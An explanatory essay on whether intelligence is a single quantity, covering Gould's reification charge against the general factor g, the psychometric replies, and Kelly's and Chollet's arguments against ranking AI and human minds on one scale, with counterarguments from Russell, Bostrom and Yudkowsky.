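# The reification charge against treating intelligence as a single quantity

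## What reification is, and Gould's case against g

Reification (from the Latin *res*, "thing") is the error of treating an abstraction, such as a statistical summary, as a concrete thing or cause. In the study of intelligence, the charge is mainly aimed at the general factor, or *g*. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* summarizes this tendency as a number. Critics accuse some psychologists of inferring from this number, without justification, that there is a capacity in the head that people have more or less of. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known accusation in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), a history of attempts to measure mental worth. Critics of arguments about AI risk, including the technology writer Kevin Kelly, have since made related charges against the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence.

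The complaint about reification is older than IQ tests. John Stuart Mill, in his notes to the 1869 edition of his father's *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*, described a tendency to believe that "whatever received a name must be an entity or being". When people failed to find the entity, Mill added, they supposed it was unusually mysterious rather than concluding that it did not exist. Alfred North Whitehead, in *Science and the Modern World* (1925), called the mistake of taking the abstract for the concrete "misplaced concreteness". His main example came from physics, where he thought scientists had mistaken a useful abstraction, the bit of matter at one place and one instant, for what the world is made of. Whitehead did not object to abstraction itself, and a critic who brings the reification charge can likewise accept the number *g* while disputing what people take it to be.

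### Three claims about one number

Someone who says that general intelligence exists may mean any of three things. The *summary claim* is that one number captures much of the variation in people's scores on many tests. The *cause claim* is that this number measures a real capacity, which makes the scores rise and fall together. The *ranking claim* is that the number ranks people, or minds in general, from less to more intelligent. The summary claim is about psychometric *g*, the general factor as a statistical summary, and the cause claim is about psychological *g*, the general factor as a real capacity that causes the scores to correlate.

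A person can accept the summary claim and reject the cause claim. A cost-of-living index summarises thousands of prices, but economists don't think it causes them. The ranking claim also needs its own support, because different weightings of the same scores can each give a sound summary yet rank people differently. Suppose one pupil scores 70 in reading and 50 in arithmetic, and another scores 50 and 68. With equal weights, the first pupil leads by 60 to 59. If arithmetic counts for three fifths of the total, the second leads by 60.8 to 58. Even if a common capacity is real, it might account for only a little of what people can do, so a ranking based on it might not be useful.

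Gould often doesn't separate these claims. In the chapter on factor analysis, he describes reification as the notion that intelligence is a "thing" with a place in the brain and a definite degree of heritability, and that a single number can measure it and so rank people by how much they have. That description contains the cause claim, the summary claim, the ranking claim and a further claim about genes. Elsewhere he is more careful. In his introduction he treats reification and ranking as two fallacies, and describes ranking as the habit of ordering complex variation along a single ascending scale. Later in the book he blames the misuse of tests on "reification and hereditarianism", the second being the belief that differences in tested intelligence are largely inborn and hard to change.

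The book reached a large audience. In *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, a hostile retrospective review, the psychometrician (a specialist in mental measurement) John B. Carroll (1995) found that yearly citations of the book in the social sciences rose from 18 in 1982 to 62 in 1991. He also noted that the first reviews were almost uniformly enthusiastic in the literary press but critical in most of the scientific journals.

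### From correlation to g

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores go together. To compute one, a psychologist converts each score into a distance from the average, in units of the typical spread (the standard deviation), multiplies each person's two distances together, and takes the mean of the products. The result lies between −1 and +1. It is +1 if each person's two distances are equal, 0 if there is no linear relation between the sets of scores, and negative if high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. Scores on different mental tests almost always correlate positively, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold. Some of these correlations could have been negative, for instance if time spent on words had come at the expense of numbers and good readers had tended to be poor at sums.

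The English psychologist Charles Spearman offered an explanation in 1904. He had collected schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics, and measured how finely they could tell musical pitches apart. The correlations in his best-known table run from 0.83, between classics and French, down to 0.40, between pitch discrimination and music. Spearman inferred that all these activities draw on one common function, and that anything else affecting performance is specific to the activity.

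Spearman's hypothesis of a single common factor, *g*, goes further than the positive manifold because it restricts what the correlations can be. If *g* is the only thing that two tests share, their correlation must equal the product of their separate correlations with *g*. For example, three tests that correlate 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 with *g* must correlate 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48 with one another. With four or more tests, a psychologist can check whether the correlations fit this pattern, and Spearman believed that his did. He later suggested that *g* was a kind of mental energy, available to the whole brain, that drove separate "engines" for particular tasks.

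Factor analysis is the family of methods that grew out of this work. It summarises many correlated measures by a few underlying dimensions. Gould explains it mainly through principal component analysis, a closely related method. On a graph with reading scores on one axis and arithmetic scores on the other, each pupil is a dot. If the scores correlate, the dots form a long, tilted cloud. The line along its length is the first principal component, and it accounts for more of the variance, the total spread of the scores, than any other line. The second component runs at right angles to the first and accounts for the remaining variance. If two tests correlate 0.8, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance. If they are uncorrelated, no line accounts for more than 50%. The procedure is the same with more tests, although the graph then needs more dimensions than anyone can draw.

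### Gould's argument

Gould set out his case in the book's sixth chapter, titled after "the real error" of Cyril Burt, the British psychologist whom many suspected of inventing data on twins. Gould thought that, whatever Burt had done with his data, his worse mistake was a conceptual one adopted from Spearman. The argument has six steps.

1. Nearly all mental tests correlate positively, and a set of such tests will usually yield a first principal component that accounts for a large share of the variance.
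2. Measures can correlate, and so yield a strong first component, without having any interesting cause in common.
3. Where there is a common cause, the component does not identify it, because rival causes would produce the same correlations.
4. The first component is only one way of placing axes through the data. Other placements account for just as much of the variance, and in some of them no general factor appears.
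5. So the mathematics alone gives no reason to treat *g* as a real thing.
6. Spearman, Burt and their successors had nothing else that would justify treating it as one.

If this is right, there is no good reason to believe in psychological *g*, and ranking people on one scale loses its theoretical support. Gould was fairly kind to Alfred Binet. Binet designed his 1905 test to find pupils who needed help, and he offered his scale as a rough practical guide. According to Gould, Spearman and Burt, rather than Binet, gave the scale a theory.

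Gould grants step 1 and calls the mathematics "unassailable", but the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, pointed out that test makers build in much of the agreement. They drop questions that correlate poorly with the rest, and they advertise a new test by its close match with the Stanford-Binet, the established American IQ test. He wrote that inferring a real thing from the resulting agreement is like proving that God exists by noting that every book of the Bible mentions him. This is a fair warning about agreement between the parts of a single IQ test, or between tests modelled on one another. It explains much less of the agreement in Spearman's table, because nobody had chosen French marks and pitch discrimination for how well they correlated.

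For step 2 Gould compares two sets of data. Early in his career he had used these methods on bone measurements from pelycosaurs, the extinct reptiles (as he called them) that include the sail-backed *Dimetrodon*. The first component accounted for 97.1% of the variance, and he read it as body size. That was reasonable because big animals have bigger bones throughout, so in a sample of large and small animals all the measurements rise together. The second set contains five quantities recorded over a run of years: Gould's age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of a pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies. All five increase, so they correlate strongly and produce a strong first component. That component is meaningless because the quantities rose over the same years without any real common cause.

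The arithmetic is the same in both cases. We can read the reptile component as "body size" because we know how animals grow, and that knowledge came from outside the analysis. The nonsense matrix shows that a large percentage does not prove a cause. It is a weaker guide to what we should believe about mental tests, because trends over time often produce empty correlations, and test scores taken from many people at about the same age do not have that problem. The tendency of good readers to be good at sums surely needs some explanation.

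Step 3 concerns which causal explanation of *g* is right. Gould offers two and calls them "the two most contradictory". One is that some people do well on most tests because they were born smarter, and the other is that they do well because they had good schools, enough to eat, books at home and loving parents. Either would produce a positive manifold, so we cannot tell from the manifold which is right. Carroll objects that the two are contradictory only if one of them has to be the whole explanation.

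Another difficulty is that Gould's two readings differ on where differences between people come from, so a person could hold the second and still believe in psychological *g*. Good food and good schools might build up a general capacity, which then raises every score. The reading that would threaten psychological *g* is that a comfortable childhood improves vocabulary, arithmetic and the rest separately, with no common capacity in between. Correlations among scores do not by themselves exclude that reading, so step 3 still holds. But the contrast Gould drew is a better argument against hereditarianism than against reification.

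### Four tests and two sets of axes

Step 4 is the most technical part of the argument, and Gould relied on it most. Each test can be represented as an arrow, with all the arrows starting from one point. The higher the correlation between two tests, the smaller the angle between their arrows. When every correlation is positive, the arrows form a loose bundle, and the first principal component runs through its middle. A psychologist does not have to leave the axis there. Rotation replaces one set of axes with another that accounts for the same total variance, much as turning the grid on a map does not move the towns.

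For example, suppose two verbal tests correlate 0.8 with each other, as do two arithmetic tests, while tests of different kinds correlate 0.4. The first component then accounts for 65% of the variance, and all four tests correlate 0.81 with it, so it looks like *g*. The second component accounts for 25% and separates the verbal tests from the arithmetic ones. Two minor components share the last 10%. Keeping only the two large components and rotating them together by 45 degrees puts one axis near the verbal tests and the other near the arithmetic tests.

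| | First component | Second component | Axis near verbal tests | Axis near arithmetic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with each verbal test | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with each arithmetic test | 0.81 | −0.50 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Share of total variance | 65% | 25% | 45% | 45% |

The two axes account for 90% of the variance both before and after rotation, and either pair gives exactly the same estimates of the original correlations. The rotation removes only the general factor, replacing it with a verbal ability and an arithmetical one of equal importance, so a pupil now has two scores.

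The choice matters most for uneven pupils. A pupil who scores one standard deviation above average on both verbal tests and one below on both arithmetic tests comes out exactly average on the first component, the same as a pupil who is average on every test. On the rotated axes, the uneven pupil scores high on verbal ability and low on arithmetic. The second of the original components also captures this difference, so it is lost only when psychologists report the first component alone, as they do when they reduce intelligence to a single number.

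In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone rotated the axes towards the clusters in real batteries of tests and found several "primary mental abilities" where Spearman had found *g*. Gould calls him "the exterminating angel of Spearman's *g*", but also criticises him for treating the primary abilities as real divisions of the mind. Gould's reason is that if rotation undermines *g*, it undermines them too.

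Rotation leaves the positive correlations among the four tests unchanged. Their common element now appears in the two figures of 0.22, which measure the slight lean of each verbal test towards the arithmetic axis and of each arithmetic test towards the verbal one. The tests lean this way because the axes are at right angles, while the two clusters are closer together. Axes drawn straight through the clusters meet at about 64 degrees and correlate 0.44, and from that correlation a psychologist can again extract a general factor, one level up. Gould knew this, but he answered that such a "second-order" *g* is only a fancier way of reporting that the tests correlate positively, and that it is usually weak. Carroll and Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, both rejected that answer.

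Gould's own reptile study raises another problem. Its axes can be rotated like any others, and an analyst could split the size component between two new axes, but nobody would conclude that pelycosaurs were all the same size. So a factor's disappearance under rotation is no evidence that the factor is unreal. It shows only that the mathematics doesn't settle whether the factor is real. That is enough for step 5, though Gould's language about *g* vanishing can easily suggest more.

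### What Gould allowed

Gould accepted that a factor may have a causal meaning when independent knowledge of the things measured supports it, though readers often think he denied that any factor could stand for something real. He had treated one as real himself in the reptile study. He criticized Spearman and Burt for taking a factor's meaning from the mathematics. For *g*, the independent support would have to come from outside the table of correlations, for instance from work on the brain.

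That makes the argument depend heavily on step 6, a claim about the state of the evidence that could go out of date. Gould still held it in 1994, when he reviewed Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's *The Bell Curve* and described factor analysis as the "key and only rationale" for *g*.

Lewontin's version of the charge leaves no such opening. He defined reification as "the conversion of abstract ideas into things", and counted intelligence among the mental constructs that depend on history and culture. He wrote that looking for its site in the brain is like trying to map Valhalla. The biologist Bernard Davis (1983), who attacked both men, quotes Lewontin's conclusion that the error is built into "the atomistic system of Cartesian explanation", which would make it a fault of much of modern science. If Lewontin is right, no discovery about the brain could rescue *g*, because there was never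 anything to discover. Gould sometimes argues similarly, as when he calls intelligence a "nebulous, socially defined concept". But this argument from the meaning of the word is separate from the one about components and rotation, and it is harder to sustain. People had a rough, socially shaped notion of heat long before thermometers existed, and it turned out to correspond to something real.

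## How psychometricians answered

Most psychometricians who replied to Gould said they had never held the belief he accused them of. Carroll agreed that a factor is not a physical entity, and added that factor analysts don't take it for one, "or if they do, they can be in error". In his view a factor is a source of variance, a dimension or a "latent trait", and it helps to explain test scores much as gravity and mass help to describe physical events. Jensen began the same defence in a hostile 1982 review of Gould's book and expanded it in *The g Factor* (1998). There he called *g* a construct, like magnetism or potential energy, and argued that something can be a construct and still be real. He wrote that the force of gravity is as real as the chair he was sitting in.

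In *Neo-Lysenkoism, IQ, and the press*, Davis argued that scientists measure properties, such as length, rather than things. A property of the brain may depend on connections between distant regions, as the transfer of information through a telephone network does, so *g* could be real without having its own location in the brain. Davis also asked why the reification charge should not apply equally to the special abilities that Gould seemed to accept. But Gould had already made that charge against Thurstone's primary abilities, so he could agree that it applied to them too.

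In much of their reply, psychometricians conceded Gould's point about the mathematics. Jensen wrote that the methods of factor analysis "cannot tell us what is responsible for the emergence of the factor", and that a factor itself needs explaining. Carroll thought the claim that a factor is a cause was only a hypothesis, which later work might confirm or refute. The remaining dispute is over whether anyone had made the mistake Gould described.

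Spearman proposed a mental energy, which is certainly a claim about a cause. Carroll answers that Spearman offered it as a hypothesis, and that seems fair, because someone who guesses wrongly at a cause has not confused a statistic with a thing. Burt is harder to excuse. In *The Factors of the Mind* (1940) he warned readers not to take factors for entities, but in *How the Mind Works*, a popular book of the 1930s, he had told the public that psychologists understand intelligence as "inborn, all-round intellectual ability". So Gould's charge was fair against some users of the method, but not all of them.

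The comparison with gravity is also of limited help. Jensen quotes the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who said that physicists define gravitation as whatever is responsible for falling apples, tides and the motions of the planets. Such a definition works only if one thing is responsible for all of them. Physicists had good reason to think so, because they could use Newton's law to calculate both tides and the paths of comets. The two sides in the intelligence debate dispute whether one thing is responsible for test scores.

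Carroll also argued that measuring people on any attribute ranks them, and that this is harmless unless someone treats the measurement as a measure of worth. He pointed to item response theory, a family of models in which tasks run from easy to hard and a person tends to pass tasks up to some level of difficulty and fail harder ones. These models are a good reason to accept a scale of, say, vocabulary, but they don't supply a single scale for intelligence as a whole. Carroll himself thought that the everyday notion of intelligence covers "a veritable plethora" of dimensions.

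### The general factor after rotation

Gould had argued that *g* disappears when a psychologist rotates the axes towards the clusters of tests. Carroll replied that some positions for the axes are better than others. By Thurstone's criterion, "simple structure", the best axes are those on which each test depends clearly on a few factors and hardly at all on the rest. If the axes are allowed to correlate, the data then determine how closely they do. In the four-test example they correlate 0.44, so *g* reappears as a second-order factor.

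Two clusters are too few to determine the factor. As Jensen explains, they fix only the geometric mean of their correlations with *g*, which is the square root of the correlation between the clusters. Here that mean is 0.67. Both clusters might correlate 0.67 with *g*, or one might correlate 0.89 and the other 0.50. A third cluster removes the ambiguity. If verbal and arithmetic ability correlate 0.56, verbal and spatial ability 0.48, and arithmetic and spatial ability 0.42, then a single general factor must correlate 0.8 with verbal ability, 0.7 with arithmetic ability and 0.6 with spatial ability.

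Thurstone himself came to accept a second-order *g*, in a 1941 study of eighth-grade pupils and again in his 1947 textbook. Carroll complains that Gould portrayed this as a grudging surrender. Thurstone had expected almost from the start that his primary abilities might correlate, and he reported them as uncorrelated in 1938 mainly because he lacked a good technique for treating them as correlated. He later recalled that he had also been following the advice of a colleague, Thorndike, that too many innovations in one paper would weaken its effect.

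The two sides also disagreed about the size of *g*. Gould wrote that second-order *g* rarely accounts for more than a small percentage of the information in a set of tests. Carroll called this an egregious error and estimated that a general factor typically makes up about half of a test's common-factor variance, the part it shares with other tests. They were dividing by different totals, but Gould's figure is too low with either one. In the four-test example, if *g* contributes equally to every test, it accounts for 40% of each test's variance. Another 40% belongs to the verbal or arithmetic cluster and 20% to the test alone. So *g* makes up half of the common variance and 40% of the total.

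A large general factor is still weak evidence of a general cause. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi used a computer to generate a thousand random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. A single factor described 47% of the variance on average, though nothing had caused the correlations. When he limited the correlations to between 0 and 0.5, the average was 29%. He says the usual figure on real intelligence tests is around a third. Positive correlations among all the tests mathematically guarantee a general factor, which is often large.

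Gould was therefore right that second-order *g* restates the positive correlations. But the algebra does not explain why the correlations are positive. Jensen has a good reply to the suspicion that test makers created them. He defines a mental ability without mentioning correlation, so abilities in his sense could have turned out to be unrelated. According to Jensen, psychologists have tried for a century to write even a few mental test items that are truly uncorrelated, and have always failed.

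### The same factor from different tests

If *g* depended mostly on the choice of tests, different batteries would produce different general factors. Jensen reports a check using the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, which has a verbal half and a "performance" half that relies on tasks such as puzzles and patterns. The general factors from the two halves correlate at 0.80.

Wendy Johnson and colleagues, in *Just One g* (2004), compared three test batteries that different researchers had built for different purposes. Krakauer (2026), reviewing the evidence in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the batteries' general factors correlated at more than 0.95. These correlations are between estimated factors, with measurement error and the quirks of single tests removed, so a person's IQ can vary more from one battery to another than the correlations would lead a reader to expect.

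Carroll cautioned that a *g* taken from mostly verbal tests may lean towards verbal ability, so a good measure needs a wide variety of tests. He described *g* as "flavored" by its ingredients, a phrase Jensen quotes with approval. Even so, the results are strong evidence against the idea that *g* is an accident of one battery. They support the summary claim about as well as a statistical finding could. Whether they support the cause claim depends on what else could produce the same agreement.

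### Models without a general cause

Krakauer lists three theories that accept psychometric *g*, at least in a limited form, but deny psychological *g*, the capacity supposed to underlie it.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed the oldest of them, the sampling model, during the First World War. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, statistically independent elements. Each test draws on 50 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 50. Two tests will share about 25 elements, which make up half of each test's variance, so the two scores correlate about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first principal component accounts for about 55% of the variance. Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as typical of real test batteries.

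The model can also reproduce the pattern that Spearman took as the mark of a single common factor. If three tests draw on 81, 64 and 36 of the 100 elements, their expected correlations are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, the same as in the earlier example of three tests with only *g* in common.

Sampling also explains the agreement between batteries. If two batteries each have ten tests, and every test draws on 50 of the 100 elements, their total scores will correlate about 0.91. Their general factors, estimated without what is specific to single tests, will correlate close to 1 because both approximate the sum of all 100 elements. That sum is a good summary of a person, but it doesn't make the elements rise and fall together.

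Lloyd Humphreys, an American psychologist who favoured Thomson's theory, defined intelligence as something like this sum: a person's whole acquired repertoire of intellectual skills and knowledge. Jensen objected that a scientific construct should explain its effects rather than list them. That is a reasonable view of what makes a theory satisfying, but it gives no reason to think that a single cause exists.

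Jensen's better objection is based on cases of brain damage. Some patients lose one ability almost entirely but keep others that normally correlate highly with it. Jensen argued that if two abilities shared many elements, destroying one should damage the other. He compared the mind to two electric motors running off one battery. Both slow down as the battery fades, but a fault in one doesn't affect the other. In the 100-element model, a test could lose its 25 unshared elements without affecting a second test, but if it lost all 50 of its elements, the second test would lose half of its own. The objection therefore counts against the simplest sampling model when an ability is almost entirely lost, but it has less force when the damage affects a single step that only one of the tests needs.

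In the second theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from lessons in arithmetic, for instance, and reasoning well makes it easier to pick up new words. Han van der Maas and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), adapted an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit each other:

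dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is a person's current level of ability *i*, and the left-hand side is how fast that level is changing. The number aᵢ sets the speed of growth, Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* strengthens it. The first term on the right describes growth that levels off at Kᵢ, and the second adds the effects of all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up above Kᵢ by an amount that depends on the others.

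If two abilities help each other with a strength of 0.25, and people's limits for the two are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the adult levels will still correlate 0.47. More abilities with mostly positive links produce a positive manifold and a general factor, although the equation contains no term for general intelligence. This result requires abilities to help each other enough, and the equation cannot show that they do so in real children.

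Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway offered a third account in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016). It resembles Thomson's, but it identifies the elements and does not treat them as equal. Many different tests draw on a limited set of executive processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as on skills specific to words, numbers or shapes. Strength in one kind cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. Suppose solving a word puzzle requires getting both an executive part and a verbal part right, and a person independently gets the first right half the time and the second nine times in ten. The person will solve 45% of such puzzles, and perfect verbal skill would raise that only to 50%. A weak executive process therefore lowers scores on many tests.

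Jensen described *g* as a distillate of "some relatively small number of basic cognitive processes" that enter into a wide variety of tests. If there is more than one such process, a defender of *g* can call their joint efficiency general intelligence, and a critic can say that there is no single capacity, though both expect to observe nearly the same things.

### Evidence from outside the correlations

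Gould wanted support for *g* that did not come from factor analysis, and defenders of *g* most often cite prediction. Krakauer, drawing on work by the sociologist Linda Gottfredson, calls *g* a strong predictor of job performance, educational attainment and health. This counts against the view that IQ tests measure nothing of consequence. But it does not identify a cause, because a sum of separate abilities would also predict success at any job that needed many of them.

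Davis pointed out that the heritability of IQ, the share of its variance in a population that is associated with genetic differences, would be the same whether the test measured one general ability or a collection of independent ones. He was answering Gould, who thought that refuting *g* would also refute the hereditarian case. But the point works equally well against anyone who cites heritability as proof of *g*, and Shalizi uses it that way.

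Shared genetic influence is more relevant than heritability alone. Javier de la Fuente and colleagues, in *A General Dimension of Genetic Sharing Across Diverse Cognitive Traits* (2021), analysed DNA data on seven cognitive tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They found that a general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance in the tests. Such a factor could mean that many genes affect one general capacity, but mutualism could also produce it. In the two-ability example, a gene that raised only the first ability's limit by one point would eventually raise the first ability by 1.07 points and the second by 0.27, so a geneticist would find the gene associated with both.

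Brain studies leave a similar choice open. Rex Jung and Richard Haier's parieto-frontal integration theory of 2007 linked differences in intelligence to a network of regions towards the front and the upper back of the brain. Krakauer counts this as a claim about psychological *g*. A network used in many tests might support one capacity, but it might equally support the several overlapping processes that Kovacs and Conway describe.

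The evidence also conflicts on which tests measure *g* best. Psychologists distinguish fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which is knowledge and learned skills. Jensen reports that fluid ability was almost identical to *g* in five studies by Jan-Eric Gustafsson. Yet individual subtests with more cultural content tend to correlate more strongly with *g*, which would suggest that crystallised ability is closer to it. *More than just 1 g*, a recent article on the problem, calls the two results seemingly paradoxical. It accepts that a biological theory of *g* might explain the second, since mastering and remembering a culture's knowledge is itself demanding. That explanation may well be right, but a theory that can explain either result gains little support from them.

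To tell a common cause from a network, researchers need to see what happens to the other abilities when one changes. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism predicts this pattern, although some unmeasured influence on both abilities could also produce it.

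Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took several more at about 70. Those with more education did better in old age than their childhood scores would suggest, and the model that best fitted the data had education improving particular skills directly rather than by raising *g*. So schooling seems to raise many scores without raising any general capacity. A believer in psychological *g* can answer that schooling teaches skills and leaves the underlying capacity unchanged.

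Mutualism has its own trouble explaining the results of training experiments. If abilities strongly helped one another, practising one should improve the others. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) pooled the results of experiments on training working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds. People improved on tasks like the ones they had practised, but the experiments gave no convincing evidence that their reasoning improved. Weak links between abilities might still produce the observed correlations over a whole childhood, an effect that a few weeks of training could not reveal.

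## The charge against AI risk arguments, and the replies

The dispute over *g* is about differences among people. Even if those differences are good evidence for *g*, they give no reason to think that one scale could rank a person, an octopus and a computer program. Many arguments about AI risk seem to need such a scale, because they start from the prospect of machines more intelligent than people.

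The best-known attack on that starting point is by Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for Wired, the magazine of which he was the founding editor. It is also on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Put in order, his main claims are these:

1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of cognition, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and short-term memory, each with its own range.
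2. Species and machines have these in different mixtures, so there is no ladder of minds.
3. "Smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept".
4. Every design trades one ability against another, so no single machine will do everything better than people do.
5. The takeover scenario depends on machines that are smarter than humans, so it is a myth.

Kelly invites readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a blue whale, to show that there is no ladder of intelligence. No scientific measure would settle the order. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly also argues that bacteria are as highly evolved as humans, since both have been evolving for the same three billion years. That comparison is weaker, because species that have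 evolved for equally long can still differ in any given ability, as cheetahs and tortoises do in speed.

Kelly ends more cautiously than he begins. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI low but above zero, and agrees that engineers should try to give AI systems human values. But he could hardly put any probability on superhuman AI if "smarter than humans" meant nothing.

Kelly does not use the word "reification", but a commentator in The New Atlantis praised him for exposing the "false reification" of intelligence as a unified thing, and quoted Gould in support. But Kelly mainly attacks ranking, the other of Gould's two fallacies. Ranking does not require reification, since a machine could outrank people on a scale that only summarised many abilities and caused none of them.

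### Being ahead on everything

Two things can differ in many ways and still be easy to compare. Suppose three abilities matter, and a human scores 5, 6 and 4 on them. One machine scores 7, 8 and 6, and another scores 9, 2 and 9.

| | Scores | Average with equal weights | Average if the second ability counts for 60% and the others for 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5, 6, 4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Even machine | 7, 8, 6 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
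| Uneven machine | 9, 2, 9 | 6.7 | 4.8 |

A machine that is at least as good as a human on every dimension of ability, and better on some, is ahead under any set of positive weights, so we can rank it above the human without deciding which abilities matter most. A machine that is better on some dimensions and worse on others is ahead only under some weights.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes this reply to Kelly with an example from baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting skill. Every major-league center fielder is far better than the post's writer at all of these, and is therefore a better center fielder. One reader objected in the comments that we know the component skills of center field but may not know those of intelligence. That is a fair objection to anyone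 who claims to have checked that a machine is better than people at every component skill, but it doesn't make it meaningless to say that a machine could be.

Some of the standard definitions in the risk literature already avoid a single scale. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a superintelligence as any mind that far outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote both definitions in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), along with passages in which Bostrom describes a machine rising past a human "baseline" towards the combined intellect of humanity. So Kelly was right that Bostrom pictures intelligence as a line on a graph, but Bostrom's definition doesn't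 depend on that picture.

Bostrom's "virtually all" matters because beating people at every ability gets harder as the list of abilities grows. If a machine has a 90% chance of beating people at any one ability, independently of the rest, it has a 12% chance of beating them at everything on a list of 20 abilities, and about a 1 in 38,000 chance on a list of 100. Real abilities are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are too low, but a definition that allowed no exceptions might never apply to anything.

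The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave two answers to Kelly in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020). The first is that a machine could exceed people on every relevant dimension. The second is that a machine could be dangerous even if it did not. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet Russell observes that chimpanzees survive only because people allow it.

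Kelly could accept that humans are not strictly smarter than chimpanzees. But he would then also have to accept that a species can lose control of its future to another that is not strictly smarter. He could no longer infer that "the takeover scenario is a myth" from "smarter has no meaning", and would need another reason to think that machines will not gain that kind of advantage over humans.

### Must generalists lose to specialists?

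Kelly's other reason is that a mind must trade performance for generality. He compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs passably but none very well. If he is right, no machine will dominate people. But this is an engineering claim, and evidence can count against it.

A trade-off limits what a designer can do with fixed resources. Suppose each point of ability requires one unit of resources. The human profile of 5, 6 and 4 requires 15 units, and no other profile using 15 units can match or beat it on all three abilities. The even machine, at 7, 8 and 6, requires 21. A designer who put all 21 units into the first ability would get a specialist that beat the even machine there by 21 to 7, but the even machine would still beat the human on all three abilities. Kelly's claim that generalists must lose to specialists is therefore compatible with a generalist machine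 that outperforms people.

Since 2017 developers have spent far more points, many of them on general-purpose systems. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, contrasts language models with earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Developers trained language models for a purpose too, but the training opened up a vast range of other uses. *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (Duraisamy, 2026) describes the result as "jagged expert-level competence across many cognitive tasks".

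Kelly's recent writing fits that description. In two 2026 posts on The Technium, he described both the strengths and the limits of AI. *Three Modes of Cognition* presents an uneven machine: he judged that language models greatly exceed humans in "book-smartness" but fall short in their grasp of the physical world and their ability to keep learning from their mistakes. In *Slop Style*, by November, he was admiring AI-made music videos about scientific papers. Making one requires command of the science and skill in composing, writing lyrics, choreography and cinematography, and Kelly called it "a job for a superhuman". He expects a single AI to make feature films as well.

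He still thinks intelligence has many dimensions. He restated this view in The Technium's *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, while predicting that everyone's theory of intelligence, including his own, would turn out to be profoundly wrong. He also still expects different AI systems to be good at different things. But he seems to have changed his mind about how much one system can do well, and a system with five kinds of expertise is hard to reconcile with the Swiss Army knife comparison.

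### Chollet and the "no free lunch" theorem

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, went further than Kelly in a 2017 essay by denying that general intelligence exists at all. He was arguing against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

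Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance on average across all possible problems. For example, four coin tosses have 16 possible sequences, and whatever the first three tosses are, one sequence continues with heads and one with tails. If all 16 are equally likely, every rule for predicting the fourth toss will be right half the time. Chollet concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a particular problem. He argued that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses, and asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days.

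The theorem is correct, but it gives as much weight to worlds without any regularities as to worlds like ours. Yudkowsky's example of what a general method can do in a regular world is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at the start. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

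Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any tosses and 5/6 after four heads in a row. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, no rule does better than one that always gives heads a probability of 73%, but after 73 heads in 100 tosses Laplace's rule is close, at 72.5%. After only 7 heads in 100 tosses, Laplace's rule gives 7.8%, while the fixed rule still gives 73%.

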